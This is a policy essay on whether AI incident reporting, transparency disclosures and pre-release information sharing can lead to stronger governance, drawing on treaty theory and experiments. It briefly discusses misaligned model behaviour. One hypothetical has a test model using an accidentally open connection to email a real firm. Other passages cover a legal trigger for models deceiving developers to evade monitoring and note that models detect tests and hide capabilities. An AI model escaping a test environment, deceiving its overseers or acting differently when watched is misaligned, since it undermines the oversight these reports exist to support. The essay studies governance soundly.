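# AI reporting and oversight measures as a first step towards stronger governance agreements

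## What the reporting measures are and what they are expected to lead to

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by the computing power they use or by their revenue. Most of what outsiders know about these models comes from the companies themselves, and governments have begun to ask for this information more regularly. Governments want companies to tell them when something goes wrong, publish accounts of their testing and safety practices, and let them examine new models before release. A few jurisdictions require some of this by law, but much of it is still voluntary.

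Many people who want binding limits on advanced AI would start with reporting measures. A government or company that would refuse a licensing system may well accept a duty to file a report, and supporters hope the smaller agreement will make the larger one easier to reach.

### The three measures

An incident report gives notice of a particular event in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes harm, or another outcome that a law lists as reportable. The developer usually files it with a public authority. The EU and California deadlines collected in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) run from 24 hours to 15 days. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also describes voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. The public rarely sees what companies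 file. It can consult open databases, which draw on press coverage and public submissions, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that these often lack the detail needed to learn from an incident.

A transparency disclosure is information that a developer publishes about a model or its own safety practices. It might be test results or a safety framework, the company's written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. Developers usually publish disclosures when they release a model or revise the framework, and readers see only what the developer chose to include. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

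Pre-deployment information sharing means that a developer privately gives a government or an outside evaluator test results, or access to the model itself, before release. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), told US agencies to design a voluntary scheme of this kind. A developer can give the government access under confidentiality terms for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The public does not see what is shared. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

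In a hypothetical case, a developer tests an unreleased model on a mock purchasing task in an environment that staff believe is sealed, but somebody has left one network connection open. The model looks up a real haulage firm and writes to it as a customer would, and a clerk replies. An engineer finds the exchange the next morning and closes the connection. No money has moved and nobody has been harmed.

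If the developer shares test results with a government evaluator before release and includes the emails, the evaluator may read about them within weeks. It can then ask for the logs or run the same task on its own machines. On release day, the developer publishes a document about the model's testing, which may include a paragraph describing the emails in the developer's words and without the firm's name. Journalists and rival companies would learn of the emails then, possibly months after the event. An incident report would reach an authority fastest, but the developer might never have to write one because nobody was hurt.

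### What counts as an incident

Whether those emails must be reported depends on a definition that researchers have not agreed on. Wei and Heim found no consensus in July 2025. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues compared the definitions in use and found them still inconsistent, mainly on whether harm must already have happened.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event that causes harm. This covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also requires harm, but sets a higher threshold. The clerk's case is not an incident under either definition. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts events involving "harm or near harm" and could include the case if it became known.

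California's frontier AI law, SB 53, falls somewhere in between. Three of its four reporting triggers require death, injury or other actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether this fourth trigger applies depends on facts that only the developer has at first, such as whether the model concealed what it was doing and what the testers were trying to elicit.

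A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, though Wei and Heim use "incident" for both kinds of event. They also distinguish two earlier stages, the hazard and the situation. In the haulage case, the open connection is a hazard. Running the model with the connection open is a situation, because the hazard now touches the outside world. The emails are the near miss, and if the firm had sent a lorry and lost money on it, that would have been a harm event.

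The main argument for collecting reports of near misses is that they are far more common than incidents that cause harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and another medical estimate that near misses can outnumber harm events by up to 300 to one. An authority that collects only reports of harm therefore has a very small sample to learn from. However, a wide definition means more paperwork for companies and more reports for officials to read, many of them useless. It is also hard to decide what counts as a near miss, because much of what an AI agent does unsupervised could have caused harm if "could" is interpreted loosely enough.

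Vague wording also causes problems. Wei and Heim note that when US road safety rules left it unclear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety. One of them later recalled cars for the problems it had disputed.

Some reporting systems exist so that others can learn from a failure, and some exist to hold a company accountable for it. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both, because the two aims require conflicting designs. An engineer will write freely about a failure such as an open connection if the report has no consequences, but the lawyers will write the report if it could lead to a fine.

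### What makes an agreement harder

People who call reporting a "weak" measure may mean that it is optional, that it is vague, or that nobody has the power to enforce it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) calls the corresponding properties of a rule obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is the degree to which the rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly it states what they must do. Delegation is how far they have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each property is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The paper mainly discusses treaties but also applies the scheme to domestic statutes, and the scheme fits AI rules fairly well. The placings below are rough.

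| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report (the US pre-release scheme) | Low: a developer may decline | Moderate: a time limit, with much left to agree | Some: the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count |
| Statutory report (California) | High | Mixed: an exact deadline, a loosely worded trigger | Moderate: an agency receives the report and courts can interpret the law |
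| Audit | High if a law demands it, low if a company has only promised it | Depends on whether an agreed standard exists | Moderate or high: an outsider judges the company |
| Power to block a release | High | Often low | High: an authority decides before the public gets the model |

Audits vary more than the other measures. On 29 September 2026 six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, whatever its level of capability.) The accord includes independent audits, but the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* indicates that the commitments are moral rather than legal. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges remain voluntary, and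 the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An audit required by statute, with a right to see internal logs, would be a very different measure.

A power to block releases could be legally binding but quite vague, a combination that Abbott and colleagues describe as a common response to uncertainty. US antitrust law, for instance, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to work out what they are. An authority charged with stopping dangerous models would similarly have to decide which models are dangerous, with little evidence. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. The amount of discretion the authority would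 need helps explain why governments hesitate. Trump's June order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The three dimensions don't measure how much a rule requires or whether anyone obeys it. Abbott and colleagues deliberately treated those questions separately. In their example, people normally drive at 50 miles per hour on a road, and a sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them down more than a limit of 55. Similarly, a strictly binding law can require a company only to file a one-page form and change almost nothing about how it builds models. The harder measures that advocates say should follow reporting are rules that constrain conduct, such as mandatory audits, licences, a power to block a release, or limits on training. Making reporting compulsory raises its obligation but does not make it a harder measure in this sense.

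Agreements sometimes become stronger over time. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer set out its members' obligations in general terms, and the Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later. Abbott and colleagues declined to call this a tendency, citing the whaling regime, whose level of legalization stayed roughly constant, and the move from fixed to floating exchange rates, where it fell.

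### Three senses of consensus

A claim that "there is consensus" on reporting could mean that people say they favour it, that laws, treaties and company commitments include it, or that developers and governments actually do it. Any of these can be true without the others, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

The audit pledge has a written text and the support of six companies, but the pledge itself will be tested only when somebody reads an auditor's findings. A practice can also begin before any binding text requires it, which leaves it fragile. American developers have given Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, early access to new systems. In 2026 the Trump administration asked them not to. It then withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph story that The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed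 in October. The administration could have made and withdrawn the request without any change in opinion about the value of testing.

### The strategy as four claims

Several policy organizations and experts support starting with the easier measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, convened experts in Italy and then urged policymakers to document areas of emerging consensus and use them as "a springboard for tackling harder issues". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach. In September 2026, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that voluntary commitments are a start, but that real safety will need enforceable standards and independent oversight.

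GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by Carnegie, gives the fullest account of how one step should lead to the next. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is an attempt to ease this dilemma. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, government bodies check their claims, and later policy draws on the resulting evidence.

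That argument contains four claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

1. Reporting measures attract wider agreement than harder ones. Surveys bear on what people say, comparison of legal texts and company commitments on what is written down, and the diplomatic record on what rival governments will accept from each other.

2. Once adopted, reporting measures yield reliable information. The working of existing AI reporting systems is the most direct evidence, and aviation and nuclear power offer a much longer record. There are reasons for doubt in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public transparency alone cannot settle whether safeguards exist, because many key details are confidential and take expert judgment to interpret. An honest developer may also publish misleading results. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use,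 so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release.

3. The information, and the institutions that grow up around it, make harder measures easier to agree. Histories of treaties and of other regulated technologies bear on this, as do statistical studies of disclosure laws. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgment. If she is right, disclosure is necessary for good rules, but it could still turn out to be far from sufficient. The result might be a thoroughly documented industry with no limits on it.

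4. Reporting measures do not become a substitute for harder ones. A government with a reporting law can tell voters that it has acted, and a company can point to its disclosures whenever somebody proposes a licence. Theory gives arguments in both directions. Experiments can test the worry directly, by offering people a weak measure and then seeing whether they still back a strong one, and treaty histories show where the parties stopped. The September accord is too recent to count for much either way, though Duball took it to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation.

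## Theoretical arguments for and against starting with weak agreements

A government may begin with reporting measures because it does not know enough to write stricter rules, which is mostly a problem between officials and the companies they regulate. It may also begin there because it does not trust the other side to keep a stricter agreement, which is mostly a problem between rival states. Advocates often conflate these reasons, but they call for different first steps. Officials who lack information need detailed and accurate reports, whereas a government that lacks trust needs to see its rival give something up.

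### The information argument

The information argument starts from the claim that officials who write detailed AI rules today will probably get some of them badly wrong. Models change quickly, and the science of testing them is immature. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out that early drafts of the EU AI Act left out foundation models altogether, the general-purpose models that now underlie many products. Such an omission does more damage if it is hard to correct.

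The argument also depends on the missing evidence already existing, and its supporters say that the companies have it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 2024 index of openness in which major developers averaged 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigations and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. These scores show that the companies disclose little, but not how much they know, and they may not know much about the effects of their models. A duty to disclose produces no evidence on questions that nobody has investigated, so a reporting law may have to require companies to run tests as well as report the results.

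The disclosures must also be true. According to the California report, ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. The report draws the lesson that somebody independent has to check what a company reports, without suggesting that AI companies share the oil industry's motives. This check is the "verify" in "trust but verify", and the "trust" rests on the companies' greater expertise.

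Someone in government then has to use the reports. Kolt and colleagues think an official recipient needs secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. They expect building this capacity to take governments a lot of time and talent.

If all these premises hold, disclosure with outside checks should come before detailed rules. The premises support only this order of steps and don't ensure that a legislature will take the later ones, even though Singer and colleagues write in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

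### The cost of waiting

Collecting reports before choosing a rule can prevent more harm than choosing immediately, even though evidence takes time to collect. Suppose officials can choose between two rules, only one of which works, and they cannot yet tell which. The right rule would prevent 10 units of harm a year for ten years, and the wrong one would prevent none. If they pick at random today and can never change the rule, they prevent 50 units on average. If they spend two years collecting reports and then adopt the right rule, they prevent 80.

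That result depends on when the harm comes. If 60 of the 100 units fall in the first two years, waiting prevents only 40, fewer than the blind choice prevents on average. The result depends even more on the assumption that officials can't correct a mistake. Officials who pick at random today, collect reports anyway, and switch after two years if they picked wrongly would prevent an average of 90 units when the harm is evenly spread and 70 when it comes early, more than waiting prevents in either case. The example leaves out the burden that a wrong rule puts on companies, which could make waiting the better choice. Still, the case for waiting rests mostly on the risk of lock-in, and an expiry date on the first rule would weaken it considerably.

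Delay can also lock in weaknesses. The California report gives the example of the early internet, which engineers designed for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers warned about its security in the 1970s. In 1988 the Morris worm, a student's runaway program, reached 5–10% of connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted the student but didn't fix the underlying weaknesses, and by the time the network was commercial, it was too late to secure its foundations. The report also notes that nearly a decade passed between Volvo's three-point seat belt and the American mandate, and that society has a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

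Singer and colleagues raise the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research. Models might then improve so fast that an annual report would describe systems that developers had already replaced.

### The trust argument

Two rival governments may know what limit they want and still fear that the other will cheat. The economist Thomas Schelling described a remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In his example, two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first has to worry that the other will keep its money, so neither pays. If they split the million into many small payments, neither risks more than one payment at a time, and each payment tests the other's good faith. For the same reason, Schelling thought that parties facing a major issue might need to find minor ones to negotiate for "practice".

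A worked example shows when this succeeds. Two states are considering a joint limit on AI training. If both comply, each gains the stake. If one complies and the other cheats, the one that complied loses twice the stake. The first state puts the probability that its rival is trustworthy at 0.6. With a stake of 100, the expected value of complying is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20.

It should refuse. Shrinking the stake does not help by itself, because a bet on these terms breaks even only at a probability of two-thirds.

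Now suppose the states begin by exchanging incident reports at a stake of 10, and an untrustworthy rival is impatient and cheats at the first chance. The opening round is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, but it reveals whether the rival is trustworthy. If the rival cheats, the first state leaves. Only a trustworthy rival reaches the round at 100, which therefore adds 0.6 × 100 = 60. The whole sequence is worth 58.

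This fails if the exploiter is patient. It reports honestly when the stakes are 10 to get the chance to cheat when they are 100. Every rival now behaves well in the opening round, so the state learns nothing from good behaviour and the probability stays at 0.6. The state gains 10 from the small agreement but expects to lose 20 from the larger one. If it understands this, it stops at the small agreement, which works perfectly for years but never grows.

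Most real cases would fall between these two. The sequence is worth 24 if half of all exploiters are impatient, and moving up to 100 makes sense if more than a quarter are.

Whether an exploiter cheats early or waits depends partly on how much larger the next stake is. Suppose cooperating earns the stake and cheating earns twice the stake. If the stake rises from 10 to 100, an exploiter can cheat now for 20, or cooperate now for 10 and cheat later for 200. It will cheat early only if it values later gains at less than a twentieth of their face value. If the stake rises only to 15, waiting earns 10 now and 30 later, so any exploiter that values later gains at less than a third of their face value will cheat early and reveal itself. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, who tested the idea in the laboratory, accordingly advise in *Starting Small* that the later stake be larger, "but not too much larger".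 Going straight from incident reports to limits on training looks like a very large step.

Watson (1999), in *Starting Small and Commitment*, is more hopeful. In his model, the partners jointly decide how the stakes change over time. In the most efficient arrangements, they generally start small, bad partners reveal themselves quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at the outset. In a summary of the research that used arms treaties as an example, Watson explained that the low initial stakes are meant to tempt parties with no interest in long-term cooperation to cheat early, when they can do little damage. The parties may therefore learn nothing about each other from a first agreement that nobody breaks.

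Whether reports can build trust also depends on what the sender risks by making them. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Filing a form that carries no risk offers no such reassurance, since a dishonest government would file it too. Telling a rival about an embarrassing accident, or letting its inspectors in, is riskier and so more reassuring. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the optimists' view, benign states can always find a signal that is risky enough to be believed but safe enough to send. Rewarding reports makes such a signal harder to find. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a tension between inducing cooperation now and building trust for later. This tension could arise if a government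 rewards every report it receives, because its rival then has a reason to report regardless of its intentions.

Most of these models have two players, but *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd, 2000) showed that small opening gestures can also work in a larger group, which is closer to the position of several states or companies. The logic also applies to a company that does not know how a regulator will use its disclosures. In *Starting small to communicate* (2020), one side sends information and the other privately knows how far their interests conflict. When the potential conflict is large, the stakes start low and rise. A developer might similarly share minor test results, see how the agency uses them, and only then disclose information that could hurt the developer.

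### Agreements that ask for little

By the 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties even when nobody punishes violations. They blamed most failures on vague wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control. They recommended technical help, better ways to settle disputes and, above all, more transparency. States that expect to be caught have less to gain from cheating, so on this view a reporting system produces much of the compliance by itself.

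Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with an analogy about school orchestras. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both districts' orchestras play almost without error, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. Similarly, governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so high compliance may only show that they chose treaties that require little of them.

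To allow for this, Downs and colleagues measured a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. They used a model of tariffs to explain why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries each start with a tariff of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each country can respond to cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a threat never to cooperate again supports a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper treaties should need stronger enforcement wherever each side does better by cheating.

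A high compliance rate is hard to interpret when a law requires what companies already do. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025 anyway, so they would probably comply with a law requiring one whether or not it led to stronger agreements.

Downs and colleagues looked for policy areas where rules had become steadily stricter, and settled on trade and European integration. In both, enforcement became stronger as commitments deepened. Under the old trade regime, any party to a dispute could veto the ruling, and members had authorized sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which came with much deeper commitments, made rulings and retaliation almost automatic. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, however. Downs and colleagues also had to set aside the deep arms cuts around the end of the Cold War, which lacked enforcement provisions, because the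 Soviet Union was collapsing at the time.

Their account of oil tankers is more useful for thinking about reporting. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limit many times over. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see, and port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Transparency mattered a great deal, but it was combined with an easily checked rule and a costly penalty.

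Deeper agreements may also attract fewer members. The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that when no one can force states to join an environmental treaty, many will join only if cooperation adds little to what they would have done alone. If the treaty requires a lot, each state is tempted to stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. Downs and colleagues report that a plan to protect the Mediterranean won consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and that pollution increased. They suspected that regimes with many members tend to be shallow, but admitted that they did not know whether states have to choose between depth and broad membership.

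Frontier AI has far fewer relevant parties than climate change, which should ease the trade-off between deep commitments and broad participation. But a deep agreement among most of the leading developers might achieve little if the most reckless one stays out.

### Whether a weak rule takes the place of a strong one

A shallow agreement could be harmless and simply lead nowhere. The more serious worry is that it takes the place of a deeper one.

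The California report's history of tobacco regulation offers some support for the concern that weak rules can block stronger ones. In 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. The first federal rule, two years later, required one line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Manufacturers preferred this disclosure rule to the alternatives. They had lobbied for it, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. Weaker federal regulation then pre-empted stronger action by the states. The companies also funded research organizations that kept calling for more studies, which complicates the argument for gathering evidence before acting. Nobody can say what Congress would have done without the label, so the case shows how a weak rule can block stronger ones but doesn't prove that the label led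 to weaker regulation overall.

Schelling saw a version of this danger in diplomacy. If East and West settled every small dispute, he wrote, only the "ultimate issue" would remain, and they might find it harder even to open talks on it. He also noticed that someone under threat can advance in steps too small to trigger a response. Similarly, a developer might report a series of modest advances in capability without any single report prompting a government to act.

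Participation is growing, since SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. If a state adopted California's framework and added a power to block releases, that would be evidence that depth is growing too.

### Routes from weak to strong

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that softer agreements are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty and help governments cope with uncertainty about how much a rule will burden them. In 2004 they described several pathways to stronger cooperation. States can join a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims, and add specific limits later. They can also start with non-binding rules and then make them binding. Alternatively, a few willing states can accept deep commitments at once and let others join afterwards, which avoids the weak first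 step.

In 2018, Michael Pahle and co-authors advised governments to identify what blocks a stricter climate policy and to choose early measures that remove the obstacle. This is a sharper test of which first steps will lead to stricter policy than a description of possible pathways. Subsidies for solar power, for instance, can lower its price and create companies that profit from a tighter limit on carbon, making the stricter policy less expensive and more widely supported.

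Downs and colleagues had conceded that changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, because such changes reduce the temptation to cheat. But they doubted that policymakers knew how to bring these changes about deliberately. Pahle's advice is an attempt to do so.

The theoretical case for starting with AI reporting is mixed. A reporting system could help with some obstacles to licensing, namely the lack of accepted tests, trained auditors and officials who understand the models. But companies and governments also resist limits because they fear losing to a rival, and reports do little to reduce that fear unless they show that the rival is holding back too. Reporting also doesn't obviously create an industry that would gain from licences, apart from the auditors. As a first step, it therefore suits places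 where the main obstacle is ignorance rather than a race between rivals.

### Why a company would report its own failures

Every argument for reporting assumes that reports arrive. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when it pays to confess. Let *s* be the full penalty for a violation that the authority discovers, *p* the chance of discovery, and *r* the reduced penalty for someone who reports. Leaving aside aversion to risk, a violator reports if

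*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

If the full penalty (*s*) is $1 million and the chance of discovery (*p*) is 10%, a company that stays silent expects to pay $100,000. It will report if the reduced penalty for reporting (*r*) is no more than that, so the discount has to be at least 90%. Setting *r* equal to *p* × *s* leaves deterrence unchanged, since the violator expects to pay the same either way, and the authority saves the cost of investigating those who come forward.

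The required discount grows as the chance of discovery falls. In the haulage case, where a model emailed a real firm during a test, an outsider would almost certainly not have found out. If the chance of discovery was 1%, even a 95% discount would be too small. For near misses, the formula therefore implies an almost full safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who report a failure promptly and in full.

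Fines are only part of the cost. Suppose that a public report would also lose the company $300,000 in business. With a 10% chance of discovery, silence has an expected cost of $130,000 (10% of $1.3 million), while reporting costs $300,000 even if the authority waives the fine. The company keeps quiet unless the chance of discovery is above about 23%. Confidential reporting avoids the lost business, but it also keeps the information from the public.

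Kaplow and Shavell gave several reasons why violators in practice often do not report themselves. They thought the reduction in penalty for self-reporting was often too small. A company may also underestimate the penalty or the chance of discovery, or not realize that it has broken a rule. Or it may know that its own violation is unlikely to be discovered. This would often be true of a frontier developer, because most of the evidence is on its own servers.

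The formula also implies a problem with introducing reporting first and inspections later. If an authority cannot inspect, *p* is just the chance of a leak or a visible accident, and a company that expects neither has no reason to report itself if doing so carries any penalty. Self-reporting therefore works best when the authority already has some of the powers that reporting is meant to lead to. Protecting whistleblowers, as the California report recommends, raises *p* without an inspectorate.

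Governments can also offer rewards. In *The Regulation Dilemma*, Potoski and Prakash (2004) describe incentives for businesses that monitor their own compliance with environmental law and promptly report and correct violations. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute safety information should receive what others contribute. That gives a company a reason to join even where the chance of discovery is low, although it might contribute only its least embarrassing material.

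### What each theory predicts

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Officials use particular reports to write rules that differ from earlier proposals | Reports pile up and the proposals stay the same |
| Trust | Some parties cheat or leave while stakes are low, and the rest accept gradually larger commitments | Parties behave well for years, then cheat at the first large stake |
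| Depth | Compliance is high but conduct changes little; stricter agreements bring penalties or fewer members | Many parties accept and keep costly limits that nobody enforces |
| Substitution | Support for stricter rules falls after a weak one passes, and companies back the weak rule when a strict one threatens | Support holds steady or rises |
| Sequencing | Harder measures follow where reporting removed a specific obstacle | They follow just as often where the obstacle remains |
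| Self-reporting | Companies report more when the discount or the chance of discovery rises | The number of reports does not respond to either |

Some of the easiest facts to collect do little to show which of these arguments is right. Parties might fully comply with a reporting rule because they are trustworthy, because they are waiting for a better chance to exploit the others, or because the rule requires nothing of them. When a strict law follows a reporting law, the reporting law may not have led to it, since a serious accident or a change of government could have produced both. Comparing similar places with and without a reporting rule would give better evidence, as would experiments that randomly assign the weak first step.

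## Experiments on whether a weak first step helps or hurts a stronger one

Experiments on whether a modest agreement leads to a stronger one seem to conflict. In laboratory games, groups that begin with few members or low stakes often reach a level of cooperation that groups rarely reach when they start with many members or high stakes. In surveys, people who are offered a mild policy become less willing to support a strict one. Most of the evidence comes from students playing for small sums and from questions about environmental policy, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

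### Adding members slowly

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) used a game in which each player privately picks an effort level from 1 to 7. A player's pay depends on their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. If everyone picks 7, each earns 90 cents. A player who picks 7 loses 30 cents if anyone else picks 1, while a player who picks 1 always earns 30 cents. Nobody can profit by doing less than the others, so the only reason to pick a lower number is fear that somebody else will.

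That fear grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose a player is choosing only between 7 and 1, and let *p* be the chance that everyone else picks 7. Picking 7 is the better bet if

0.90*p* − 0.30(1 − *p*) > 0.30,

which means that *p* must be above one half. In a pair, the player has to be 50% sure of one partner. In a group of twelve whose members choose independently, the player has to be about 94% sure of each of the other eleven. Earlier experiments with the same kind of game fit this well. By the fifth round, 86% of pairs had settled on 7, while every group of 14 to 16 had at least one member choosing 1.

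Weber tried to build large groups out of small ones. Five control groups played with twelve members from the start. Twelve other groups began with two members each and grew to twelve members, nearly always one person at a time. In nine of the growing groups, the newcomers had seen all the earlier results, while in the other three they had waited in another room and did not know those results.

The lowest choice was still above 1 in the fourth round at full size in five of the nine groups with informed newcomers, compared with one of the five control groups and none of the three groups with uninformed newcomers. Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers had kept everyone at 7 throughout their growth. With so few groups, the advantage over the control groups is only suggestive (*p* is about 0.1 in a one-sided test that treats each group as one observation).

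Growing slowly was also difficult. In one group, members came to expect the lowest choice to fall by one whenever somebody joined, and lowered their own choices to match. In a companion experiment Weber describes, one participant in each of four groups decided when to expand. All four expanded too fast. Two of them started again more slowly, and their groups each reached twelve members, with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

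This is weaker support for starting with reporting measures than it may appear, because Weber's successful groups started with few members but usually asked for the highest effort from the first round. They resemble a few willing states starting with a deep commitment more than states starting with a weak agreement.

The failure of the uninformed groups is more directly relevant to reporting. A government deciding whether to join an agreement needs to know how existing members have behaved, but a confidential reporting system might work well for years without providing that information. Publishing which members had met their commitments would help, even if the incident reports stayed secret.

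### Raising the stakes slowly

An experiment at Renmin University of China in July 2010 more closely resembles a sequence of agreements that deepen over time. It had 256 participants, mostly students, in fixed groups of four. Each player received 20 points a round and chose whether to give a set stake to a common project. If all four gave, each got back twice the stake. Otherwise, those who had given lost their stake.

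The experimenters randomly assigned groups to different paths over twelve rounds:

- Some faced the full stake, usually 14 points, from the start.
- Some played for 2 points in the first six rounds and then jumped to the full stake.
- Some began at 2 points and rose by 2 each round, reaching the full stake in round seven.

In the last round, all four members contributed in 61% of the groups whose stakes had risen gradually, compared with 33% of those whose stakes had jumped and 17% of those whose stakes had started high. Each path had 18 groups. Over the six high-stake rounds, the gradual groups clearly did better than those that had started high (*p* < 0.01), but their lead over those that had jumped was less certain (*p* = 0.06). The groups that had jumped did not do significantly better than those that had started high. Six rounds of successful practice may have helped little without the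 steps in between.

Until round seven, roughly 70% of the groups on both low-stake paths had been succeeding. When the stake jumped from 2 to 14 in that round, the share of individuals who gave fell by only about 15 percentage points, but the share of groups that succeeded fell by about 40, because one member too nervous to give was enough to make a project fail. On every path, fewer than a fifth of the groups that failed in one round succeeded in the next.

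A player who cared only about average winnings would have needed a 50% chance that the other three would all give, at either stake. The jump in stakes changed what people expected of each other. In a smaller follow-up, 24 participants reported these expectations. They gave when they thought the others would, and revised their view after each result. Cooperation broke down even though nobody stood to gain from breaking it, unlike in the models of starting small, where a patient exploiter behaves well until the stakes are worth stealing.

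A gradual path from incident reports to limits on training might include compulsory disclosure of test results, access for outside evaluators, audits, and a power to delay a release. Experiments cannot show how large each step would seem to a government or a company, and going from a reporting duty to audits could seem a bigger step than going from audits to licences.

Trust also carried over to new groups only briefly. When the Renmin experimenters mixed everyone into new groups, 86% of players from the gradual path gave in the first round, compared with 74% of the rest. The difference disappeared by the next round, after many of them had met partners who did not give. A developer that has learned to trust one regulator might similarly start with some goodwill towards another, but could lose it after a single bad experience.

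### Players who can cheat or leave

The Renmin game lasted less than an hour and paid about $3 on average. The players could not talk to each other, and they did not know what the later stakes would be. Governments do talk, which probably makes coordination easier. They also know what advocates hope a reporting agreement will lead to, so a government determined to avoid limits on training may refuse the first step.

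A more serious difference is that neither game rewarded cheating, whereas a developer that keeps training while its rivals stop may win the market, and a state that does so may gain a military advantage. The games do match one part of the AI problem quite well. If a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, just as everyone's pay in the games depended on the lowest effort.

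James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson had earlier tested a game that included this temptation, a prisoner's dilemma played twice by the same pair. They held the total stakes fixed and varied how they were split between the two rounds. Starting small was still the best arrangement, but cooperation in the high-stake round was low. Gradual steps seem to help much more when players fear that their partner won't cooperate than when they are tempted to exploit their partner.

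Gradual steps may also be the wrong approach once cooperation has failed. In an experiment that Theo Offerman and a co-author published in 2013, a subsidy encouraged people to contribute to a public good after they had stopped doing so. When the final subsidy was large, introducing it quickly worked better than phasing it in. Rivals who already expect each other not to cooperate might not notice a small improvement in the terms.

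Participants in the Weber and Renmin experiments also could not leave their groups. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let players leave their groups and let groups merge. Large, efficient groups eventually prevailed in most of the communities studied. Small founding groups seemed to set a norm of full effort, their members did not panic when results dipped, and doubters eventually changed their minds.

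So cooperation can survive a right to leave. But in that game, larger groups offered larger rewards, and anyone who left gave them up. A state that left an agreement to limit AI could still free-ride on the others, as Barrett warned. The result applies better to arrangements whose benefits members can withhold from outsiders, such as sharing safety information only with those who contribute it.

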